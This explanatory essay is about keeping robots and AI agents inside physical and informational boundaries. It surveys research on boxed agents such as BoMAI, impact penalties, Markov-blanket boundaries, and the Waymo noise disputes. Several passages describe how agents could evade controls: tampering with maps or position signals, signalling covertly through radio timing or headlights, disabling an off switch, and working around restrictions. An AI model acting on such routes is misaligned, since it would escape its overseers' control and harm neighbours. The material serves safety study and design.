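In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. The researchers instead calculate each plan's reward as if the person had stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

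For the yard, the operator would score each plan as if the robot had no effect on the map, the list or the official's decisions. Current-RF optimisation is a special case that assumes the protected part stays as it is now. The general method can instead use a forecast of how that part would change without the robot's influence. If the operator always closes the strip beside the pavement at four o'clock, the robot can plan for the closure but has no reason to influence it.

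The method removes the agent's reason to cause a change, but the agent still has reason to take advantage of one that happens by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues gave their agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short way. They argue that designers often want this, since the agent adapts to new circumstances. It is more dangerous at a boundary. If a technician accidentally moves the line into the middle of the road, the robot has no reason to stay on the yard side of the old line. An enforcement layer with its own copy of the map could still stop it.

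The protected part also has to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated service that recommends articles, treating the users' preferences as delicate. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

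A boundary map is fairly stable if it is kept in a locked file, but not if software redraws it each night from the robots' tracks. If ordinary position errors carry the robots 10 cm too far each day, the boundary will be 3 m further out after a month, even though no robot had an incentive to move it.

The reward is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine which effects of an action came through the delicate part, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The map file is easy to model, but modeling the official would require working out how a person would have decided in circumstances that never arose.

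### The agent in the sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a physical barrier to remove the incentive. Its theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining rewards are zero.

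BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then the agent has received all of that reward. A plan to gain money or influence outside, or to have somebody change the rules, therefore wouldn't increase its reward, even if the plan worked.

The room has to stop information as well as people. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between them and a Faraday cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues judge the operator's risk to be lower than a coal miner's and think a large company could easily afford the setup.

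One remaining gap is that the agent might believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number. To discourage this belief, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. Models in which outside events affect the current rewards should need more memory, because they must track the outside world as well as the room.

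They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models for good approaches 1. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's collection of possible models includes a correct model of the world. This makes the collection so large that no real computer could run the algorithm.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the outside world affects the current rewards needs more memory than the correct one.
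- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The evidence for the memory assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated tasks from a public leaderboard and found that larger environments generally went with larger networks. The networks' widest layer had 8 to 24 units in the three simplest tasks and 400 or 1,600 in the two most complex. They present this as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, but don't claim to have settled it. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, and they offer only informal arguments about its behaviour before then.

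Most of this protection disappears if the agent has to work in the open. A yard robot has no door between it and passers-by, technicians and the official, so its actions affect them while it is still earning reward. Even inside the room, the agent loses its remaining rewards when the door opens, and a robot, unlike a text screen, could hold the door shut.

The operator of the yard can still use part of the idea by delaying changes to the map, the list and the permits until the current shift ends. If a robot that maximises only today's reward alters the map, it loses 1 point and still has to work inside the old line, so it earns 5 instead of 6. The delay removes its incentive to alter the map. The delay doesn't help against a false position signal, which takes effect at once. It can also fail if the operator tries several policies and keeps those with the highest scores over a month, because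 that favours policies whose alterations raise their scores in later shifts.

### How much evidence there is

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their software agents had sometimes worked around their restrictions. There is much less evidence that physical machines alter their own boundaries. The car with the faulty receiver is hypothetical, Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, and nobody can run BoMAI. The strongest real example that Everitt and colleagues give is of rats that pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep.

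The reports about software agents apply more closely to some robot designs than to others. A robot run by a language model that can call software tools may be able to reach a map server much as a software agent could. A small network that outputs only wheel speeds can't edit a file, but it could still learn to drive where the cameras' view is poor.

It also matters whether the robot is still learning. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while at work, and wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. If the operator trains a policy in a simulator with a fixed map and then freezes it, the policy was never rewarded for changing the map and cannot learn to do so from later rewards. This precaution is easy to take, but it offers less assurance for a robot built on a general-purpose language model, which may have learned to get around obstacles in other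 training.

### Who may move the boundary

From January 20, 2027, European Union law will limit who can change a machine's boundary. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the machinery directive, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying degrees of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machines at all times.

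The regulation also protects the definition of the boundary. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

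These rules forbid only changes that could be hazardous, so applying them takes judgement. If the owner of the yard buys a strip of land next door, somebody has to decide whether moving the boundary by 5 m is safe. In practice, the manufacturer could fix the largest region it has assessed and store it where neither the robots nor the site staff can alter it. Staff could then draw any smaller region inside it. A robot could be allowed to shrink its own region, but never to enlarge it or change another robot's.

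Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add more detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. The amendment does not change the January 2027 date.

The machinery regulation excludes aircraft, weapons and most motor vehicles, so it won't govern the boundaries of a delivery drone or a robotaxi. For drones, the manufacturer's policy can matter more. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, used to program its drones not to fly in certain areas, such as around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025 it replaced these mandatory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the pilot bears final responsibility for a flight and that the change made its maps consistent with those of the American aviation regulator.

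DJI's software update changed only how its drones respond to a crossing. The legal restrictions on flying near airports and the drones' ability to locate themselves stayed the same. An AI agent that flies such a drone through the same controls could presumably dismiss the warning too, unless its own software treats the warning as an order to stop. Airports that had relied on DJI's fence lost that protection and had no say in the update.

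## Effects that cross the boundary when no machine does

A yard robot can stay inside an accurately mapped boundary and still wake people in nearby houses with its reversing beeper. A cross-boundary effect like this is a change that a machine causes outside the permitted region while every machine the rule covers stays inside it. A position check can't detect the effect because every robot's position is allowed.

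### What gets out of the yard

Effects can leave the yard in several ways, and some are much easier to measure than others:

| What crosses | Example from the yard | Where to measure it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | Dust blows over the fence, and oily water runs under the gate | Dust monitors on the fence, samples from the drain | Damp down the heaps, then collect and filter the water |
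| Energy | Beepers, floodlights, vibration, radio interference | Microphones, light meters, vibration sensors and radio receivers at the fence | Quieter beepers, screens, shorter hours |
| Information | A robot asks a delivery robot outside to fetch debris | The network gateway, for messages that pass through it | A short list of messages and recipients |
| Other actors | A robot persuades or pays a passer-by to bring in debris from the pavement | No natural edge, though requests and payments leave records | No payment account and no authority to hire people or command other machines |
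| Shared resources | The robots pump groundwater, draw heavily on the street's power supply or queue across the pavement | The electricity meter for power, but no natural edge for groundwater or road space | Caps on pumping, on charging and on the number of robots at the gate |

A margin sized for braking does little against dust. A mineral grain 0.05 mm across falls at about 0.2 m/s in still air. If a scoop throws it 2 m up, a 5 m/s wind carries it 50 m before it lands, and the yard is only 60 m wide. A grain a fifth of that size falls about 25 times more slowly and would travel more than a kilometre. On a larger scale, the exhaust from SpaceX's first full Starship launch in April 2023 broke up the concrete under the rocket and scattered the pulverised material up to 6.5 miles away. Damping the heaps keeps dust down, but the water carries dirt towards the drain, so limiting one route can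 shift the problem to another.

Noise adds up across machines. Sound in the open drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so a beeper that produces 90 dB at 1 m would produce about 60 dB at a fence 30 m away, roughly the level of conversation. Ten robots beeping together at that distance would produce about 70 dB. Each robot could meet a 65 dB limit while the group exceeded it, so the operator has to limit the total noise at the fence. The limit should also depend on the hour, as legal noise limits often do.

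Information has a natural boundary only where it passes through a gateway, and even there, counting messages isn't enough. Suppose the robots' radios can send only three fixed messages, one per second. Each choice of message carries about 1.6 bits, which adds up to 5.7 kilobytes over an eight-hour shift, or about a thousand words of English. Somebody outside would have to know the code, but the gateway's log would look normal. Sending one message a minute at fixed times would cut the total to about 95 bytes. A robot could also bypass the gateway by flashing its headlights at a camera across the road.

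Hired people are hard to monitor at the boundary because they may never have been inside it. Groundwater is hard to monitor because pumping lowers the water table gradually on both sides of the fence, and a neighbour's well also responds to rain and to other people's pumps. The operator can meter the water the robots take from the yard's own pump, but that doesn't measure how much the neighbour loses.

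### The Waymo cars that woke their neighbours

Waymo's cars have disturbed residents by honking without leaving the company's lots. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the first well-known case to July 28, when cars in a lot at 2nd and Harrison Streets in San Francisco began honking at one another at night. *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won’t stop honking* (Marcus, 2024) quotes Waymo's explanation that it had added a feature to make a car honk if another car reversed too close to it. The company said the feature worked well on city streets, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate" how often it would trigger in the company's own lots.

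The horn was a safety feature, and each honk may have been reasonable by itself. The trouble came from putting many cars with the same rule in a small space. Sophia Tung, a neighbour who livestreamed the lot, noticed that the honking got worse when cars bunched up or the queue backed up into the street.

Waymo updated the software, and Marcus describes the August 14 livestream as showing scores of cars manoeuvring without mass honking. It is unclear how long the improvement lasted. According to an undated NewsNation report, Waymo made at least two updates, and the honking then returned one weekend.

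The second case has lasted much longer. In November 2024 Waymo began charging cars at two lots on Broadway in Santa Monica. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) reports that residents complained about reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights, workers talking at night and traffic in the alley. A year later the city council voted 6–0 to order Waymo to stop operating there overnight. Waymo didn't comply and sued the city on December 17, 2025. The city countersued a week later.

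On July 27, 2026, a judge barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) reports that he considered the harm to residents greater than any harm to Waymo, which could still offer night rides with cars it had charged during the day. Waymo argued that losing a vital charging hub had already caused "sweeping, irrevocable harm", according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Seeks Stay of Injunction Pending Appeal of Overnight Operations Ban* (2026).

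The ban was in force for less than three weeks. City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction pending challenge* (2026) announced on August 14 that the appeal court had paused it. In September, the court extended the pause until it decides the appeal. The order Hall quotes only suspends the ban, though he describes this as overturning the ruling. The trial court has not yet decided whether the lots are a public nuisance.

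These are nuisances, and nothing suggests that any car was trying to escape or get round a restriction. But they show how little a rule on position covers, since a perfect geofence around each lot would have recorded no violation on the worst night. Most of Waymo's attempted remedies addressed something other than position. It changed the volume and frequency of the sounds, put up light and noise barriers, hired more staff and altered how the cars behaved nearby. *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (Casuso, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that the parties' efforts to mitigate the noise, lights and traffic had not been successful enough to eliminate the nuisance.

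Measuring noise at the edge would not have settled the dispute either. Waymo alleged that some people honked their own horns late at night and used smoke detectors to imitate its vehicles, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Court Halts Overnight Charging Operations at Waymo Facilities in Santa Monica*. A microphone on the fence would have recorded those sounds too. To distinguish them from the vehicles' beeps, the operator would have to compare the recordings with each car's log of when it beeped, or use several microphones to locate the source.

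In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled and produced gridlock, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Cause Community Disruption and Service Failure in California* (2025). A car that stops inside its service area breaks no geofence, but it takes up road space that the traffic behind it needs. If a whole fleet stalls at once, it can close streets to ambulances as well as commuters.

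### A box with a growing list of exceptions

An operator could try to restrict an AI's influence rather than its position. *AI that doesn't want to get out*, an early proposal on the forum LessWrong, does this for a question-answering AI. The AI gets a building stocked with energy, materials and recorded human knowledge, and a week to find a cure for AIDS. It may do almost anything within 10,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube about 21.5 m on a side. Its goal includes leaving the outside world as it would have been if the AI had spent the week in another universe.

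The proposal immediately makes an exception for waste heat, which the AI has to give off, but requires a uniform flow to prevent the AI from signalling with it or causing an explosion. The AI also has to deliver the cure, so it may leave a printed book without computer code in a chamber that otherwise contains only breathable air and a button to start another session. In an appendix, the proposer adds that vibration and changes in gravity from objects moving around inside also cross the boundary. Rather than write a rule for each effect, the proposer then asks the AI to let energy out in whatever form affects people least, minimise the information in any energy that comes in, and communicate only through the book.

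One commenter objected that no physical action affects only one chosen thing, so the instruction amounts to telling the AI not to exist. This is literally true, but a threshold easily answers it. A 200 kg yard robot 10 m from a pedestrian exerts a gravitational pull on her about one 70-billionth as strong as the Earth's, which no rule needs to ban. It is harder to set thresholds for all the effects that do matter, including those nobody has thought of. Another commenter pointed out that a nuclear explosion could count as waste heat and radiation, and the proposer replied that the rules already mentioned explosions.

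The book is a bigger gap than any of these leaks. It is the only output that people will read carefully and act on, so a plan to influence the world would work best through it. The ban on computer code doesn't stop the AI from printing a recipe that does more than its description promises. The boxed agent's sealed room has the same gap, but that design removes the agent's reason to exploit it, whereas the forum proposal relies on rules about what may pass.

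### Boundaries as Markov blankets

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, tries to define boundaries by influence in a more general way. He starts with the living things that need protection, such as a cell, a person or a country, instead of with the machine that might harm them. Each has insides, surroundings and a boundary between the two. The boundary has a passive part, which the surroundings mostly control, and an active part, which the insides mostly control. For a person, these are roughly the senses and the actions. Influence should then travel in a loop:

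surroundings → senses → insides → actions → surroundings

The missing arrows are important because they mean that the surroundings should affect a person's insides and actions only through her senses, and her insides should affect the surroundings only through her actions. Statisticians use the term "Markov blanket" for a set of variables that separates two parts of a system this way. If someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about one side tells them nothing more about the other. Critch calls his version "directed" because it has separate channels in and out, and "approximate" because every real boundary lets some influence bypass those channels.

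He measures the leaks in bits. Let V be the insides, A the actions, P the senses and E the surroundings, with a prime for the next moment. The inward leak at each step, which he calls infiltration, is

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Infiltration is the information that a person's surroundings give about her next internal state and actions, beyond what her present internal state, actions and senses already give. It is zero for a perfect boundary. A matching formula measures exfiltration, which is information leaking outward, as when somebody reads her mind.

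If a woman beside the yard hears a robot beeping and shuts her window, there is no infiltration, because the sound reached her through her senses and she decided how to respond. Dust from the robot that poisons her does infiltrate, since it changes her body without giving her a chance to decide. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language explanation of Critch's idea, treats airborne viruses as a leak for the same reason.

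In a later post, *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) applies the idea to AI containment and advises developers to define the box by information flow instead of by what people prefer. Different observers can in principle measure the same flow, but they can only infer preferences from behaviour. Measuring it on a real street is a long way off, because Critch's variables cover every detail of the world and no operator can measure them all.

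People also move. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of a grasshopper, whose boundary is made up of different parts of the world each time it jumps. In the discussion of *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, one commenter accepts that naming the variables in the blanket requires already knowing where the agent is, but maintains that agents' boundaries are still basically Markov blankets. A robot would have to detect a pedestrian before it could respect her boundary, so this approach has the same main weakness as no-entry zones around people.

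### Do speech and trade cross the line?

People often influence each other across such boundaries in ordinary life, and much of that influence is welcome. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* made this point with a list of cases, and the researcher known as davidad, who wants to use Critch's concept in a safety plan for advanced AI, answered them one by one. His definition starts from a simple model of a person, in which influence reaches her only through the usual channels. An action pierces her boundary if it makes that model predict her less well than a model that allows other routes.

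| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not, unless the sound does damage or is far outside the normal range |
| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure for her disease | Definitely not |
| Encasing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably |
| Giving her food that she would have bought | Probably not |
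| Offering a bad trade that an advert has primed her to accept | Definitely not |
| Showing her the advert | Maybe |

davidad's approach can therefore allow speech and trade, but it also allows some serious harms, which he accepts. He would add positive goals for food and water that the AI has to meet, such as providing clean water. He calls advertising a weak point of the concept and suggests that highly capable systems might have to be barred from sending people any meaningful messages. That would block persuasion, but it would also prevent a robot from warning someone that a wall is about to fall.

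Another commenter doubted that any definition could do better. It is easy to think of ways to destroy someone without piercing a narrow boundary, but if the boundary is wide enough to prevent them all, people pierce one another's boundaries constantly, and consent has to determine which crossings are acceptable. The commenter seems largely right that no definition can guarantee safety. A narrow one could still help catch poisoning and imprisonment, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

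The two best examples of harm a robot can do from inside its yard are sounding a horn at four in the morning and draining the neighbour's well. Neither appears to count as a boundary violation under davidad's distinction. Neighbours hear the horn through their ears, in the usual way, so it probably pierces no boundary unless lost sleep counts as damage. Draining the well is close to destroying the neighbour's food sources, which the distinction also appears to exclude. Both harms are therefore missed whether the boundary is drawn around the yard or around the neighbour.

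Critch uses consent to explain welcome crossings. His example is two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. One crosses the other's boundary but doesn't violate it, because the other's own decision process chose to open up. In the discussion of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the objection that surgeons cut into people gets a similar reply, that there is no conflict if the patient agreed. Consent works for a surgeon with one patient, but the operator of a yard with two hundred neighbours can't get everyone's consent to each beep, which is partly why cities make noise rules and courts settle disputes over them.

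### Choosing which effects may leave

The operator bought the robots to move debris out of the yard, so a total ban on outside effects would rule out using them. The same is true of a delivery drone or a robotaxi. A commenter on the AIDS proposal raised this problem, saying that the AI sounded safe but probably wouldn't cure AIDS.

Some side effects are also worth keeping for safety. A silent robot is more likely to run over a technician, and Waymo's horns were meant to prevent collisions. To reduce complaints, the operator could replace a loud beeper with a quieter sound or a light at night, when few people are on foot in the yard, but would need to check that the change doesn't lead to more injuries.

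The operator can extend the short list of permitted radio messages to cover everything that leaves the yard. The list might permit one lorry of debris a day, the fixed radio messages, filtered water through a single drain, and noise below a set level at the fence between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Everything else would need a person's approval. If the permitted outputs leave through a few exits, the operator can weigh the lorry and sample the drain instead of watching the whole fence.

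The permitted exits then need the closest inspection. Robots that earn reward for debris removed could fill the lorry with topsoil or pieces of the fence, and the load would weigh what the operator expected, so someone has to look at what is in it. Critch compares a well-defined job to an electrician's scope of work, which limits the methods as well as the goal. An electrician who rewired a thermostat to send emails from the customer's account would have touched only electrical equipment, but the emails would contribute nothing to the repair. The operator can likewise ask whether each thing that leaves by the lorry, the drain or the radio helps clear the debris.

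## Penalising effects instead of position

The operator can list what may leave the yard, but not every harm the robots might do beyond the fence. An impact penalty aims to cover the harms nobody listed. The robot loses reward in proportion to how much it changes the world compared with a baseline, wherever the robot itself is:

r′ = r − μ · d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, b is the baseline state and d is the distance between s and b. The weight μ sets how much reward the robot loses per unit of distance.

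In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban. A robot taking the shortest path across a room may break a vase, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would also rule out the omelette. With a suitable μ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

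### The change outside the fence

An early version of the idea comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never starts. To make that a real possibility, they send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that starting the AI makes to the probability of any combination v of those quantities:

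R = max over v of |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

The AI estimates R from its own predictions, so nobody has to measure all the quantities, and effects it cannot predict barely count. If the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing a close election, its impact still counts as low because it could not have foreseen the result. Armstrong and Levinstein would also seal the AI in a box, so that its mere presence makes no visible difference outside, and leave out quantities tied directly to it, such as its electricity use.

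The operator of the yard can apply this to a region by including only quantities outside the fence, such as the level of a neighbour's well and the noise at the nearest house. The robots can then rearrange the inside of the yard without penalty. Suppose the yard floods and the robots can pump it out quickly or slowly:

| Plan | Reward | Change in groundwater | Change in noise | Total change outside |
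|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain fast | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Drain slowly | 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Draining slowly is the better plan when 8 − 0.05μ exceeds 10 − 0.4μ, which means μ must be above 2/0.35, or about 5.7. If μ is above 160, the robots do nothing. If nobody measures the groundwater, draining fast appears to change the outside by only 0.1, and the robots don't switch to draining slowly until μ passes 40. An operator who set μ to 10 would therefore protect the well if the groundwater were measured, but the well would lose water if it were not.

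An operator who doesn't know the right μ could start with a very high value and lower it until the robots do something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range of μ may be tiny or not exist. Suppose draining slowly earned only 1 point. It would then earn 20 points per unit of change, while draining fast earns 25, so no value of μ would make draining slowly the best plan. As μ fell below 25, the robots would go straight from doing nothing to draining fast.

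Researchers have since proposed ways to avoid guessing μ. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a "slack", an allowed loss of performance. The yard robots could drain slowly with a slack of 20%, because 8 is 80% of 10, but with a slack of 10% they would have to drain fast, however far the well fell. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight automatically, much as constrained reinforcement learning adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, but somebody has to notice the harm.

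As with noise limits, the operator should calculate the penalty for all the robots together. Armstrong and Levinstein list the combined impact of many low-impact AIs as a known problem with their approach, along with the opposite problem, that a low-impact AI may be useless. They suggest exempting the AI's intended output (in the yard, the lorry of debris) from the penalty, but this leaves the output itself unchecked.

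Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way to get useful work out of AIs that are penalised for their impact. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and considers only worlds in which the other AI is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this method fails for robots that can move around and see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work.

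### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor belt example to show how much depends on the baseline. The belt carries a vase towards the edge, where it will fall and break, and a robot earns a reward for taking the vase off.

If the baseline is the starting state, in which the vase is intact, the robot rescues the vase and leaves it alone. But this baseline also penalises changes that the robot didn't cause. In a second example, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A yard robot with the same baseline would have a reason to stop the neighbours from building a shed.

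The baseline could instead be the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. The robot is then not penalised when the customer eats the sushi, because that happens in both worlds. But the vase breaks in the baseline world, so the robot keeps losing reward for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. A yard robot might clear a blocked drain, saving the street from flooding, and then block it again.

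The stepwise baseline compares the actual world with one in which the robot did nothing on its latest step only. The robot loses reward for the rescue once, when it happens. At the next step the vase is intact in both worlds, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. This comparison alone misses delayed effects, because a vase that the robot has just put on the belt isn't broken yet. The software therefore also simulates both worlds forward with the robot idle, and finds that the vase breaks in only one.

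Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a machine that needs continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the agent did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that a baseline has to be a safe policy and that designing one for such tasks is an open problem. For a humanoid, the baseline might be sitting down in a controlled way.

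Lindner and colleagues also object that some offsetting is desirable. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, in case the wind knocks over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot for opening the door and gives it no credit for closing it. The never-acted baseline gives the robot a reason to close the door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt. One proposed fix is to keep that baseline but reward the robot for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that this gives the robot a reason to avoid being shut down. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest comparing whole plans over a short window. The robot would then close the door on its way out but would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which people may have come to rely on.

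### Measuring lost and gained options

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance from the baseline. Earlier methods measured only whether the robot could still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action therefore received the maximum penalty, so a robot that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, measures how many states the robot can no longer reach:

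d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Suppose the world contains only two vases, each intact or broken, so N is 4. With both intact, the robot can reach all four states. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5, and after breaking both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. The older measure gives a penalty of 1 whether the robot breaks one vase or both.

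Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the robot could still get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

r′ = r − μ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

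Suppose a yard robot's auxiliary goals are to reach the charger, open the gate and lift a pallet, and its attainable scores if it does nothing are 10, 6 and 4. Crushing the pallet cuts the last score to 0, so the penalty is 4/20 times μ, or 0.2μ. The robot is also penalised 0.15μ for picking up the gate key, which raises the second score from 6 to 9.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in a robot's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, because a penalty on losses alone would not count what the robot gains by disabling its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, a robot that disables the switch can achieve far more of its auxiliary goals than one that doesn't.

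Both methods protect the robot's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out, and those options may not match what other people need. A robot that has no use for well water could drain the neighbour's well without losing many options of its own. The operator could add "fill a bucket from the well" to the auxiliary goals, but only if they anticipated the problem.

### Tests in small grid worlds

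Krakovna and colleagues trained simulated agents in small grid worlds and scored them from 0, for the bad behaviour, to 1, for the desired behaviour. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both cut the score to 0, because the agent took the sushi off the belt. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but one penalised using the never-acted baseline and the version of relative reachability that counts travel time scored 0. The penalty helped in a third world, where the shortest path pushes a box permanently into a corner. The agent scored 0 there without a penalty and nearly 1 with either relative reachability or attainable utility.

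Turner and colleagues compared methods in five similar worlds:

| Method | Box stays out of the corner | Person unharmed | Off switch left alone | Vase stays rescued | No interference with a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
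| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough. They reason that damage such as a broken vase gets in the way of many goals at once, so a few arbitrary goals can reveal it.

These tests gave the methods several advantages. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of μ for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer wants. An operator who had such a measure could use it as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues also gave the agents a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Turner and colleagues' full method also used a perfect model of the world, and a version without one failed the off-switch test.

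### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent moves around a 26 by 26 grid and earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns are fragile and have no effect on the reward, so damage to them counts as a side effect. Some levels contain "spawners", which keep producing random yellow patterns.

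Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels where nothing else changed, it helped a little. In a removal task, a weight of 1 cut the damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 and the share of the task done from 76% to 70%. The results were very different when the same task included spawners:

| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task done | Disturbance of green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
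|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow patterns change at random, so they score about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone. The penalty made the agent disturb them far more, since it gained by destroying new yellow cells to bring the grid back towards its starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale, but it didn't appear in every task. In a creation task with spawners, the disturbance of yellow patterns stayed around 0.1 until the penalty weight reached 1.5. In a third task, where agents only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

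AUP did better in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), in which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained SafeLife agents with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network derived this goal from what an agent saw while moving at random. In the creation task with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. Penalising changes from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward.

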